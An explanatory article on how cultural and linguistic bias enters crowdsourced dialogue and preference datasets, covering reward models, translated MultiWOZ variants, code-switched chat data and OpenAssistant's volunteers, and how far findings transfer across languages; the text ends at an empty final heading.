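# Cultural and Linguistic Bias in Crowdsourced Dialogue Datasets, and How Far Findings Transfer Across Languages

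## How crowdsourced conversations train a model, and where bias can enter

Developers first train a chat model, a program that answers people in ordinary language, to predict the next word across a very large body of text. They then adjust its behaviour with a much smaller set of examples and judgments. Crowdsourced dialogue data is the part of this smaller set that comes from many volunteers or paid workers. Some write messages and replies, some judge or rank replies, and many do both. Cultural and linguistic bias arises when these people differ from the model's users in ways that shape the data.

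*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, whose training method became standard. About 40 contractors supplied the human data. They were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and over 96% of the dataset was in English. For an earlier project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), 21 raters answered a voluntary survey. They came from a range of countries but were more likely to be White and American. Later projects recruited more widely, among them OpenAssistant, whose volunteers wrote in 35 languages.

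It is easy to confuse the language of a text, the country or culture of the person who wrote or judged it, its topic, and the set of answers from which a rater could choose. A contributor in Nairobi may write in English about a Spanish football club, then choose between two replies from an American model. Calling that record "English data" or "Kenyan data" describes only one of these four things.

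### From conversations to a trained model

Training on human data usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. A contributor takes a prompt, such as a message from someone whose cousin has asked to borrow money, and writes a good reply. Training then makes the model more likely to produce that reply to that prompt. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this stage. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the model is normally trained only on the replies, so it does not learn to write the prompts. The prompts still determine which subjects it practices.

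Writing good replies is slow, and most people find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one, so the next stage collects preference comparisons. A rater sees several responses to the same prompt and indicates which is better. InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine responses at a time. Each ranking can be split into pairs, giving six pairs for four responses and 36 for nine.

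No team of raters could read every response that a model produces during training, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to stand in for them. It takes a prompt and a response and predicts, as a single number, how much the raters would like the response. *Reuse Your Rewards* (Wu, Balashankar and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to use a reward model. In best-of-n selection, the unchanged chat model writes several responses, and the user gets the one that the reward model scores highest. Reinforcement learning instead trains the chat model to write responses that score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT version.

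Developers can also skip the separate reward model, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Their method, DPO, trains the model directly on the comparisons. It makes the preferred response in each pair more probable and the rejected one less probable, and it adjusts more when the model has the pair in the wrong order. DPO and reinforcement learning are both forms of preference tuning, and both usually depend on the same assumption about how people choose.

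Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but no training on human judgments. The tastes of the 40 people who supplied InstructGPT's training judgments can therefore shape a model's answers more than a hundredfold increase in size.

In the November 2026 edition of the book, Lambert writes that text from stronger models has largely replaced human writing in SFT. The shift is less complete for preference data. A human comparison costs a dollar or more, against less than a cent for an AI judgment, yet leading laboratories still treat their human comparisons as a competitive advantage. As a rule of thumb, Lambert considers human judgments noisier but less biased than AI judgments. Even when a model replaces human raters, it still matters who the raters were, because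 the model may well have learned its preferences from an earlier group of them.

### The formula behind the reward model

To turn choices into scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. Give response A the score r_A and response B the score r_B. Then:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen. If one scores 1 point higher, its probability is about 73%, and if it scores 2 points higher, about 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both scores changes nothing. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. With enough comparisons of the same two responses, the gap approaches the logarithm of the odds, which are the share of raters who chose A divided by the share who chose B.

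Suppose the rater pool, meaning everyone who rated replies for a dataset, contains two groups, and both judge replies to the message about the cousin. Reply X advises a polite refusal, and reply Y advises lending what one can afford.

| Raters | Share of the pool | Prefer X | Reward gap (X minus Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80% | 70% | +0.85 |
| Group 2 | 20% | 20% | −1.39 |
| Whole pool | 100% | 60% | +0.41 |

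The pooled preference for X is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%, so a reward model trained on both groups together scores X above Y by the logarithm of 60/40, or 0.41. Training on group 2 alone would produce a large gap in the opposite direction. Hiring ten times as many raters in the same proportions would not change the result, but if group 1 fell below 60% of the pool, the model would score Y above X even though each rater's preferences stayed the same.

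Preference tuning can then turn a modest majority among raters into near-unanimity in the model's answers. Best-of-n selection between X and Y returns X every time. For reinforcement learning, Rafailov and colleagues show that the ideal result is to multiply each response's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward, and then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. If the model started out giving X and Y equally often, a β of 1 would reproduce the raters' 60/40 split. At a β of 0.1, the odds would be about 58 to 1, and X would appear 98% of the time. Four in five members of group 2 prefer Y, but they would see it in only about one of every sixty answers.

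This arithmetic does not represent the groups. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) interprets the formula as the chance that an annotator picked at random from the population chooses a given response. In practice, that population is whoever the developer hired. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that the basic model also treats all evaluators alike. Nobody can recover the groups afterwards from anonymous pairs, because a 60% vote for X could come from the divided pool above or from a pool in which every person would choose X six times out of ten. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of these methods, cites a proof that comparisons of two responses cannot reveal hidden types of rater, and that rankings of at least three are necessary. The simpler remedy is to record who each rater is, which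 many datasets do not do.

### Where bias enters

Well before the current generation of chat models, researchers had evidence that dialogue models reproduce traits of their training data. Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2017), in *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems*, ran automatic detectors over four dialogue collections: Twitter conversations, political discussion on Reddit, film scripts, and technical support chat about the Ubuntu operating system. The detectors flagged offensive language in all of them, from 0.13% of the Ubuntu material to 4.50% of the Reddit material. The researchers then trained two dialogue models on the Twitter collection. When the models generated words partly at random, 4.06% and 3.60% of their replies were offensive, close to the 3.63% rate in the Twitter data. When they used the most probable wording, the rates fell to 0.21% and 0.48%.

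So models reproduce measurable bias, though how much of it users see depends on how the model generates text. The detectors were crude (one classed "killing a process", an ordinary computing phrase, as hate speech), and these collections were not crowdsourced. Later work supports the general point. Wald and Pfahler (2023), in *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models*, trained separate copies of one small model, GPT-Neo, on six online communities, including a Muslim forum, a Christian forum and a stock-trading group. The copies started out identical but ended up with biases that differed in kind and strength, so the differences came from the communities' conversations.

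Crowdsourcing gives developers more control over the data than scraping does, because they choose whom to hire and what to ask, but each of those choices can also introduce bias.

Recruitment is the most obvious place for bias to enter. A company that advertises in English on a freelancing site, pays in dollars and requires a laptop is unlikely to collect data from a retired bus driver in Dhaka. Selection can continue after people apply. OpenAI screened its contractors partly on how often they agreed with the researchers on a labelling task. This is a reasonable check on quality, but it also favours people whose judgements already match the researchers'.

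The topics in a crowdsourced dataset depend on who contributes and what they choose to discuss. If most volunteers are programmers, they might write 900 questions about Python and four about registering a land title in Ghana. A model trained on those conversations would have many examples of how to answer the first kind of question, but for the second it would have to rely mostly on what it learned from other topics. InstructGPT's prompts came mainly from customers of OpenAI's developer service. Those customers had joined through a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that this biased the group towards the company's own networks.

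Where people live does not determine which language they write in. A contributor in Dakar who speaks Wolof at home may write in French, because she learned to write in French at school and the website has no Wolof version. The dataset then includes a Senegalese contributor but gains no Wolof text from her.

Rating guidelines can lead raters to record preferences they don't hold. If raters are instructed to reward direct answers, one who finds a blunt refusal rude will still mark it as the better response. This probably happened with InstructGPT. The model tended to hedge when a simple question had one fairly clear answer, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had instructed raters to reward humility about what one knows.

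A rater can only choose among the candidate responses on the screen. If four replies about the cousin all advise a polite refusal and differ only in length, a rater who would have lent the money may pick the shortest. The comparison then records a preference for brevity and nothing about the rater's view of family obligations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, makes the same point about quality, noting that when every rejected response is obviously bad, the data may teach a reward model about format or refusals but nothing about subtle truthfulness. A later dataset, Community Alignment, was designed to fix the problem of similar candidates.

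Finally, training data can omit disagreement among raters. If two of three raters find a joke about mothers-in-law funny, a dataset that keeps only the majority verdict loses the third rater's view. Often only one person labels an item. To save money, most of InstructGPT's comparisons were labelled by one contractor each, although contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that the average preference may be the wrong target, for instance when a text mostly affects a minority group whose members' views should count for more.

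In principle, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a smaller reward gap between two responses when annotators are divided over which is better. But *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models gave similar gaps to pairs on which annotators disagreed and pairs with high agreement, even after training on every annotator's label. A developer who looks only at these scores would have little reason to suspect that people had disagreed.

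### Why language is a poor stand-in for culture

The language of a conversation doesn't reliably identify the speakers' culture, but many datasets record little else about them. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) gives the example of a medical question in Spanish. The person asking might be a patient in Buenos Aires, a doctor in Madrid or a health worker in rural Oaxaca, Mexico, and health beliefs, clinical norms and available resources differ among these places. A single culture can also include several languages, as *Culture is Everywhere* (2025) notes. So can a country, which means that a study that samples India only in Hindi will miss many people who speak Tamil or Bengali.

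Researchers know this but still use language, mainly because it is always available. Other details of a speaker's background are known only if someone recorded them. The survey *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024) calls such measurable substitutes proxies for culture. The usual proxies are language, country and value survey results, often in combination.

*Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025), for example, relies on the language of its prompts to bring out a culture, without naming a country. It compares the opinions in the model's answers with results from the World Values Survey. Other studies tie each language to particular countries. *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) pairs Spanish with Argentina and Mexico, Arabic with Iraq and Jordan, and English with the United States alone, which leaves out English speakers in Nigeria or Britain. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value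 Alignment in LLM* (2025) covers 20 countries and, where possible, picks ones whose main language is fairly exclusive to them. This makes the pairing clearer but the results less informative about languages that many countries share.

Value surveys at least start from people's own answers. The World Values Survey polls representative samples of each country's population on topics including religion, family and the economy. *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025), for example, uses 44 of the survey's questions for each of five countries. But a national average hides differences within a country, and someone's answer about the importance of religion is weak evidence of which of two chat replies they would prefer.

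*Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) argues that proxies like these reveal only part of a culture, and that a test that looks cross-cultural may cover only a small part of one. Convenience explains much of their appeal. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 375 papers and found that people who build cultural datasets rely more on coarse proxies than on established social science frameworks, which are more precise but harder to apply at scale.

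Language still affects how a model behaves. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) put the same everyday questions to models in different languages and found that the answers drew on different cultural contexts. In effect, the language of the question stands in for the user's culture, just as it does when researchers use language as a proxy for culture. A user in Oaxaca who writes in Spanish may get an answer suited to whichever Spanish-speaking country dominated the training data.

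### Three questions about transfer

Cross-lingual transfer is the degree to which something learned or found in one language holds in another. The source language is the one in which people gave the feedback, and the target language is the one in which developers use or test the result. Researchers who report that something "transfers" may be answering any of three questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

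One question is whether a training signal from one language works in another, for example whether a reward model trained on English comparisons can pick out better replies in Spanish. Wu and colleagues expected that it could, because they assumed that a good English response is usually still good when translated into Spanish. They considered this a modest assumption, but allowed that judgments may differ more on tasks that depend on culture. There was already some encouraging evidence, since InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in other languages even though its fine-tuning data contained very few such instructions.

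Technical success in the target language doesn't show whether people elsewhere share the original raters' preferences. Ouyang and colleagues ran a limited test of whether preferences carry over from some raters to others. They split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four, and tried to predict the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, against 72.4% for raters whose choices were in the training data. The small drop suggests that the reward models had learned more than individual quirks. But all five groups came from one team working from the same instructions, so the result cannot show what raters in Lagos or Lima would have chosen. Finding that out requires people in those cities to judge the same responses.

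A translated test may not measure the same thing as the original, a problem psychologists call a lack of measurement invariance. Suppose an English questionnaire asks raters how "assertive" a reply is, and the translator picks a word closer to "pushy". Scores in the target language might fall even if raters there like the reply just as much, and a researcher who compared the two averages would mistake the effect of the translation for a cultural difference.

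## MultiWOZ and its successors: translating English dialogues or writing new ones locally

Researchers had to move conversations between languages well before they trained chat models on human preferences. Many of them worked on task-oriented dialogue systems, which help a user complete a specific job such as booking a hotel. Transfer is easier to measure in these systems than in open conversation because a booking has a right answer, such as a table for three at 18:30. Much of the multilingual work goes back to *MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018), a collection of 10,438 English conversations about one city, Cambridge in England.

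### A tourist and a clerk in Cambridge

Budzianowski and colleagues used the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a person plays the part of the computer. One worker wrote as a tourist and another as a clerk at an information centre. *Where is the context?* (2020), a critique of dialogue datasets, notes that the 1,249 workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Several workers could contribute to one conversation, each reading the earlier messages before adding the next.

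The tourist worked from a set of instructions. In one example, the tourist had to find a four-star hotel in the centre with free wifi, for three people and five nights from Monday, and then a moderately priced restaurant nearby serving Australasian food, or British food if there was none. The tourist also had to book a table for the same group at 18:30 and get a reference number. The clerk typed each requirement into a web form, which searched a database of the city, and then wrote a reply. The form had a field, called a slot, for each kind of detail, such as price range or number of people, so the clerk's entries also served as training labels. Other workers, who first had to pass two trials, labelled what each message did, such as making a request or offering a booking. Their agreement reached 0.884 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

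This setup fixed much of the content in advance. The dialogues were about Cambridge, wherever the workers lived, and covered restaurants, hotels, attractions, taxis, trains, a hospital and the police. When Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) adapted the data for *Multi3WOZ*, a version in four languages, they found a disproportionate number of colleges and guest houses. Teams that collected Chinese dialogues from scratch chose a different range of topics. According to *Contextual Semantic Parsing for Multilingual Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2021), the 11,000 dialogues of RiSAWOZ also cover films, television, computers, cars and courses, while the 6,000 of CrossWOZ include the metro.

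The setup also determined how users ask for things. The tourist lists requirements to a stranger, and the price can be cheap, moderate or expensive. A question like "Where would you take your parents?" doesn't match any slot. The labels for courtesy follow the conventions of English-speaking customer service: a greeting, a "you're welcome", a goodbye, and a question about whether the customer needs anything else.

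### Four ways to move a request into Arabic

Suppose a tourist in the English data writes, "I'd like a moderately priced gastropub in the centre of Cambridge. Could you book a table for three at 18:30?" A developer wants an equivalent request for Arabic speakers in Dubai.

The cheapest method is post-editing, in which people correct a machine translation. All the labels carry over and each line matches the English, so researchers can compare systems across languages directly. However, the translated dialogue can have an Arabic speaker asking, in correct Arabic, for a gastropub in Cambridge, a request few people in Dubai would make. *AllWOZ* (Zuo, Qian and colleagues, 2021) covers eight languages and includes a small post-edited training set.

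Ding, Hu and colleagues (2021) tried to fix the place names in *GlobalWoZ*. Their software replaced each name in the English dialogues with a placeholder, translated the resulting template, and filled the gaps with real places collected from travel websites. The Arabic speaker would now ask for a restaurant that exists in Dubai, but the wording would still be translated from English. They didn't simply translate the names because translated names are often hard to find online. They tested this by taking 100 attractions, hotels and restaurants from each of four cities, translating the names and searching for them. Between 58% and 70% of the searches failed in five of the six translation directions, and 37% failed from Chinese to English, compared with at most 3% for the original names.

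GlobalWoZ fills the gaps at random, so a user who asks for somewhere cheap might be sent to an expensive restaurant. Hu and colleagues found many incoherent conversations and wrong labels in the resulting data.

In a third method, the person writing in Arabic never sees the English sentence. Majewska, Razumovskaia and colleagues (2022) used it to build the COD dataset, and introduced both in *Cross-Lingual Dialogue Dataset Creation via Outline-Based Generation*. They started from a different English collection, the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset, and turned each message into a short instruction. COD has no restaurant bookings, but our request would become something like "Ask to book a restaurant", followed by the price range, the number of people and the time. A native speaker then writes the message in her own words and swaps in a restaurant she knows. One Russian contributor turned an American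 Airlines trip to Seattle into a flight to Stavropol with the Russian airline S7, and changed the price from $343 to 6,845 roubles. In a trial in Russian, this method and translation both averaged 15 seconds per message.

Multi3WOZ applied the outline method to MultiWOZ on a much larger scale. Before any dialogues were written, Hu and colleagues paired each Cambridge place with one in Dubai, Paris or Ankara that had the same price range and other fixed properties. They also removed postcodes from the Arabic data and, citing religious considerations, replaced gastropubs with Arab restaurants and nightclubs with water parks. They shifted times by up to an hour so that models could not just memorise them. The outline for our request would specify a moderately priced Arab restaurant in the centre of Dubai, for three people at perhaps 18:50, and an Arabic speaker would write the message. The resulting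 dialogues have local places and natural wording, and each has a matching conversation in every other language.

| Dataset | Languages | Dialogues per language | Quality checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllWOZ (2021) | English, Mandarin, Korean, Vietnamese, Hindi, French, Portuguese, Thai | 40 training, 50 test | People corrected machine translations |
| GlobalWoZ (2021) | Chinese, Spanish, Indonesian; 17 more by machine only | 500 corrected test dialogues in each of the three main languages; machine-made training data | Professional translators or in-house linguists corrected the test dialogues |
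| COD (2022) | Arabic, Indonesian, Russian, Kiswahili | 92 development, 102 test | Contributors passed a writing test; another native speaker reviewed the labels |
| Multi3WOZ (2023) | Arabic, French, Turkish, and corrected English originals | 7,440 training, 860 development, 860 test | Qualification round, automatic checks, and two rounds of editing for development and test dialogues |

Building Multi3WOZ took 320 native speakers, 14 months and about $64,500, but the Dubai customer still follows a script from Cambridge, asking for the same things in the same order and ending with a reference number. Majewska and colleagues acknowledged this limit in COD, where some inherited scenarios, such as making a public money transfer, are unlikely in some communities. Collecting conversations from scratch, as the Chinese teams did, avoids the English script but doesn't produce the matching conversations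 that make languages easy to compare.

Dubai is also a rough substitute for everywhere that people speak Arabic. Hu and colleagues acknowledged that they used "culture" loosely, to mean what one would expect to find in the chosen city. But in *Exploring the Lack of Cultural Diversity in Multilingual Datasets for Conversational AI*, Krause and Valdivia examined 16 popular question answering and dialogue datasets and found that many of the papers behind them defined culture vaguely or not at all.

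### The traces that translation leaves

Translationese is grammar, word order or vocabulary in a translated text that follows the source language more closely than a native speaker's would. Majewska and colleagues give examples from Russian. A professional translating "Can you find me an apartment" kept the word "me", which the Russian verb does not need. The translation of "Your visit is scheduled" used the passive, which Russians usually avoid in speech, and a word related to the English "plan". The contributor who worked from an outline wrote the equivalent of "I successfully booked the visit".

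Fifteen Russian speakers then compared five pairs of excerpts each and judged the outline version more natural in 80% of cases. The survey covered only Russian. The outline dialogues also had more familiar names, so it is hard to tell how much of the preference was due to wording.

Vasselli, Kardinata and colleagues (2025) have since automated the outline method in *Multilingual Dialogue Generation and Localization with Dialogue Act Scripting*. They had GPT-4o reduce each English line to its purpose and key details, adapt the details, and write a new line in the target language. In the Italian version, a restaurant famous for its margaritas became one famous for its Negroni. Two native speakers each of Italian, German and Chinese compared the results with professional translations of the same small talk. The Italian speakers found the GPT-4o version more fluent in 84.6% of comparisons and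 the translation more fluent in 3.1%.

Part of that margin probably came from GPT-4o tidying up clumsy source text rather than from better cultural fit. When Vasselli and colleagues used the same process to rewrite English dialogues in English, two native speakers tended to find the new versions more fluent than the originals, even though the language and setting had not changed. GPT-4o also adapted details less readily than people did, changing about 77% of those that COD's human contributors had changed, and 70% in Swahili.

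### Do translated tests overstate performance?

If translated text stays close to English, a system trained on English or on translations should score higher on a translated test than in real use. Majewska and colleagues checked this by training mBERT, a small multilingual model, on machine-translated Russian to recognise what a user wants, then testing it on three Russian versions of the same conversations. On the development dialogues it scored 48.0% on machine translations, 48.3% on professional translations and 40.3% on the versions written from outlines. The scores were closer on the test dialogues, at 35.1%, 34.6% and 31.8%. In both sets, the model scored about the same on professional translations as on machine translations, so hiring professional translators did not make the test more realistic.

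Place names have a larger effect. Ding and colleagues studied dialogue state tracking, in which the system keeps a running list of everything the user has asked for. They measured joint goal accuracy, which counts an answer as correct only if every item on the list is right. A model trained on translated dialogues with translated names did well on a test made the same way. On a test with real local names, it averaged 3.7% across Chinese, Spanish and Indonesian. Training on machine-translated dialogues with local names raised that average to 29.0%.

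The same model scored 35.8% on the test with uncorrected translations. So the uncorrected test overstated performance by almost seven points, even though it used local names. However, the five training methods that Ding and colleagues compared ranked in the same order on both tests. A cheap, uncorrected translated test may therefore be good enough for choosing between methods, but it is a poor guide to how well a product will work for users.

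Multi3WOZ has matching conversations in every language, so researchers can measure the drop in performance from English more cleanly. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) did so in *A Systematic Study of Performance Disparities in Multilingual Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*. They trained multilingual models on locally written dialogues, on English dialogues alone, or on machine-translated dialogues from GlobalWoZ, and tested them all on locally written ones. The table gives the percentage correct for recognising the user's intent and for state tracking.

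| Test language | Intent: local training | Intent: English only | Intent: translated | Tracking: local training | Tracking: English only | Tracking: translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.2 | – | – | 59.8 | – | – |
| Arabic | 92.7 | 82.1 | 72.0 | 47.9 | 1.5 | 32.4 |
| French | 89.2 | 83.9 | 66.2 | 49.7 | 3.7 | 9.8 |
| Turkish | 92.2 | 87.0 | 71.2 | 52.9 | 1.3 | 32.9 |

Transfer across languages depends heavily on the task. A model trained only on English could usually tell that a Turkish speaker wanted a restaurant, but it almost never kept a complete and correct list of the details. Training on translated dialogues helped with tracking these details, though only a little in French, and was worse than training on English alone for recognising intent. These results may not apply to other translated data, because these dialogues kept their English place names and GlobalWoZ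 has errors in its labels.

Even with the same number of locally written dialogues, tracking in the other three languages reached only 80% to 88% of the English score. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining gap mainly to the underlying models, which had learned more from English text. Part of the gap comes from the choice of measure, since all three languages come within 5% of English if each detail counts separately.

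One apparent failure in Arabic was mostly technical. A related task was to mark the exact words that state a detail, such as a time or a name. The Arabic system scored 45.2 out of 100 on this task, compared with 95.1 for English. The model splits text into fragments before processing it, and the Arabic fragments often did not line up with the labels. When Hu and colleagues adjusted the labels to match the fragments, the same model scored 81.1.

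All the accuracy scores from 2018 to 2023 are now historical, because they come from models far smaller and weaker than those in use in December 2026. The first tests of general chat models gave mixed results. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did markedly worse on *JMultiWOZ* (2024), a Japanese counterpart to MultiWOZ, than on the English original, while smaller models trained for the task did not. *Benchmarks Underestimate the Readiness of Multi-lingual Dialogue Agents* (2024) found that prompted language models came close to specially trained ones at state tracking in six languages. The prompted models scored much lower on automatic measures of their replies, partly because they wrote replies 24% to 73% longer than the trained models did.

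More recently, *Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on goal-directed dialogue games in 30 languages. In the median non-English language, scores were 10% lower than in English and running the models cost 31% more. This suggests the language gap has narrowed a good deal since the Multi3WOZ experiments, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. The games have the same rules in every language, and only the prompts and word lists are localised, so the results do not show how well a model handles requests that local people would make.

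The main lessons about collecting data do not depend on the old models. Translated dialogues keep the source city and its habits, and correcting the grammar does not remove them. A system will score too high on a test that shares wording or place names with its translated training data. In the one language where anyone timed them, native speakers wrote dialogues from an outline about as fast as they translated them, but dialogues written this way still keep the original scenario. The same choice between native and translated material arises with preference data and with the translated benchmarks that developers now use for chat models.

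### Conversations that mix languages

Every method so far produces dialogues in which a customer and a clerk take turns, usually in one language. Many multilingual people instead mix languages as they talk, which linguists call code-switching. Friends in Jakarta planning the same dinner in a group chat might write "Udah confirm sama restaurant-nya?" ("Have you confirmed with the restaurant?"), using two English words in an Indonesian sentence. One version of GlobalWoZ mixes languages, but only by inserting English names, such as those of places in Cambridge, into sentences that are otherwise in Chinese or another language. Translating an English corpus cannot show when speakers would switch languages, because the original speakers used only English.

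Farhansyah, Zhafran and colleagues (2026) collected such talk directly for *PINGPONG*. It covers five language combinations: Indonesian and English; Javanese, Indonesian and English; Sundanese, Indonesian and English; Hausa and English; and Algerian Arabic, Standard Arabic and French. For each combination, a native speaker recruited the contributors, who held 100 conversations on Discord. Half had two people, and the rest had three or four. Each group chatted for 15 minutes on an assigned topic, mixing languages whenever it felt natural.

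For comparison, the researchers had GPT-4o write conversations on the same topics. It switched languages about as often as people did, at 28% to 31% of possible points versus about 31%. But it missed much of the structure of a real group chat. Its speakers took almost equal turns and mostly answered the message just above. In the human four-person chats, some people dominated, and people replied to messages about four times as far back. People also sent several messages in a row and varied the length of their messages more.

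On a three-point scale of naturalness, raters gave the human conversations about 2.7 and the machine-generated ones about 2.1 or 2.2. Agreement between raters was slight, and the gap varied widely between language pairs. In two-person chats, the human versions scored much higher for Algerian Arabic and French (2.94 against 1.21), but the scores were nearly equal for Indonesian and English (2.72 against 2.69) and for Hausa and English.

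Farhansyah and colleagues also tested open models with roughly 3 to 9 billion parameters on answering questions about the conversations, summarising them and classifying their topics. Accuracy at choosing among five topics ranged from 30% to 63%. On the multiple-choice questions that had an answer, the models scored between 5% and 28% for conversations mixing Indonesian and English (guessing would give 20%), and between 76% and 94% for those mixing Sundanese, Indonesian and English. Each combination has its own conversations and questions, so these scores don't show that the three-language mix is easier. The questions also require local knowledge that the conversation does not supply, so a model could follow every switch of language and still answer incorrectly.

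## OpenAssistant: volunteers writing in 35 languages

OpenAssistant, which began in January 2023, let volunteers write about almost anything in their own language, whereas the native speakers who wrote Multi3WOZ and PINGPONG worked from an outline or an assigned topic. LAION, a nonprofit that publishes open datasets, ran the project to build an open alternative to ChatGPT. Some volunteers wrote as the user and others as the AI assistant.

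Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) wanted to give outside researchers the kind of human data that companies usually keep private. Their paper, *OpenAssistant Conversations*, describes a dataset of 161,443 messages in 35 languages, with 461,292 quality ratings, from over 13,500 volunteers. The dataset contains native data in far more languages than earlier collections of this kind, but very little in most of those languages.

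### How a conversation grew

Suppose a volunteer writes, "What can I cook with lentils and no oven?" Two other people each write a reply as the assistant. Someone else then answers one of those replies as the user, perhaps adding that there is no stove either. These messages form a conversation tree, with the opening prompt at its root and a branch for each reply. Any path from the root to a later message reads as an ordinary conversation, and rankers can compare the competing replies to one message. The settings changed over time, but those in the paper set a target of nine messages per tree and a maximum of five levels.

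The website split the work into small tasks so that nobody had to finish a whole conversation. Volunteers could write an opening prompt, reply as the user or the assistant, label a message, or rank several assistant replies. Labelling meant flagging problems such as spam, hate speech or the wrong language, and rating qualities such as politeness and humour on a five-point scale. Several people reviewed each opening prompt before anyone could reply to it.

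Writing prompts was so popular with volunteers that the site held a lottery to decide which ones to continue. Of the 66,497 conversation trees, 52,159 consist of a single prompt that never got an answer. Only 10,968 trees are complete, and they contain 92,365 of the dataset's 161,443 messages. Models wrote 8,576 of the total.

Volunteers earned points for each task and competed on daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. Replying as the assistant earned more than writing a prompt, because it often required research. Many of the points for a reply came later, if other people ranked it highly, and a reply marked as spam could lose points. A separate leaderboard for moderators, the "Trollboard", listed the users with the most reports and negative labels. Moderators could delete a single message or everything a user had written.

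The moderators also banned people who pasted in ChatGPT answers. Automatic searches looked for telltale phrases. The two that Kilcher and colleagues quote, "as a large language model" and "knowledge cutoff after September 2021", are in English. A search for those phrases would miss a ChatGPT answer in Thai, so some of the supposedly native text in other languages may come from a model.

### Merging several people's rankings

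Because preferences vary widely, several people ranked each set of replies independently. Kilcher and colleagues merged the rankings with a voting rule called ranked pairs, also known as Tideman's method. It compares the replies two at a time and counts how many people preferred each one. It then accepts these results in order, starting with the most lopsided, and skips any that would contradict the results already accepted.

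Kilcher and colleagues give an example in which two people rank three replies A, B, C and one person ranks them B, A, C. Everyone prefers A to C and B to C, and A beats B by two votes to one, so the merged ranking is A, B, C.

The rule about contradictions matters when majorities go round in a circle. Say seven people rank the same replies:

| Number of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C |
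| 2 | B, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B |

A beats B by five votes to two, and B beats C by the same margin. C beats A by four to three. The method keeps the two stronger results and skips the weakest, so the final ranking is A, B, C, even though most of the seven voters preferred C to A.

This is a reasonable way to get one usable ranking, but it hides disagreement. In OpenAssistant's published data, each reply has a single final rank, and its ratings appear as averages. Each message has a language tag and an author ID, but no field for country, age or gender. Nobody can use these records to check whether people in Mexico and Spain ranked replies differently.

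The rankings may not reflect personal taste, because Kilcher and colleagues told rankers to ignore their own beliefs and judge how well each reply followed the project's guidelines, with accuracy and helpfulness first. Replies also had to be polite, friendly and concise, and include warnings on risky subjects such as medicine and law. If someone asked for the assistant's opinion, the reply had to present at least two common viewpoints without adopting any of them. Contributors also had to avoid text that broke the law in Germany, the UK, the US or their own country.

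One set of guidelines therefore governed the whole project, so the rankings are better evidence of whether a reply followed the guidelines than of what readers in each country like. Kilcher and colleagues found that models trained on the data also followed the guidelines closely.

### Who volunteered

English and Spanish account for about 71% of the messages, and Spanish has more than four times as many as Russian, the next language. Kilcher and colleagues expected English to come first because the project grew out of an English-speaking community of open-source machine learning enthusiasts. They attribute the large amount of Spanish to publicity from prominent figures in the Spanish machine learning community.

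A language's number of speakers was a poor guide to how much data it received. Basque, which has under a million speakers, has 947 messages in the first release, while Arabic has 666 and Bengali has 82. Hindi does not appear, nor does any language native to sub-Saharan Africa. Catalan, Basque and Galician together have 3,546 messages, which suggests Spain was well represented among the volunteers. The language tags cannot confirm this because they give no country for Spanish or English, although they do identify Portuguese as Brazilian.

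The number of volunteers also makes the data look more varied than it is. A small group of heavy users wrote a large share of it, and Kilcher and colleagues warn that these users' values and interests are overrepresented. The leaderboards may have encouraged this by rewarding people for contributing more. Some users may also have entered text with automated tools.

The best-known figures on the volunteers, 89.1% male with a median age of 26, come from a survey that the project announced on Discord, the chat service where its community met. Only 270 people answered, or about 2% of the volunteers. An earlier count of 226 answers included 201 from men and 10 from women.

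Those 270 people were not a random sample, so the share of men may be off by more than a random sample's margin of error, which would be under four percentage points. The announcement reached people who used Discord and were active at the time, and Kilcher and colleagues note that weak English may have put others off. Contributors who had already lost interest probably never saw the survey, which may help explain why about 96% of respondents said they were glad to have contributed.

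A strong male majority is still likely, given how lopsided the answers were and where the project recruited. But the survey counts people, while a model is trained on messages, so even an accurate profile of the volunteers could be wrong for the data. Overall averages, such as the figure of 26, also hide any differences between language communities. For example, the Thai contributors might have been mostly students and the Catalan ones mostly retired engineers.

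### Where the languages run out

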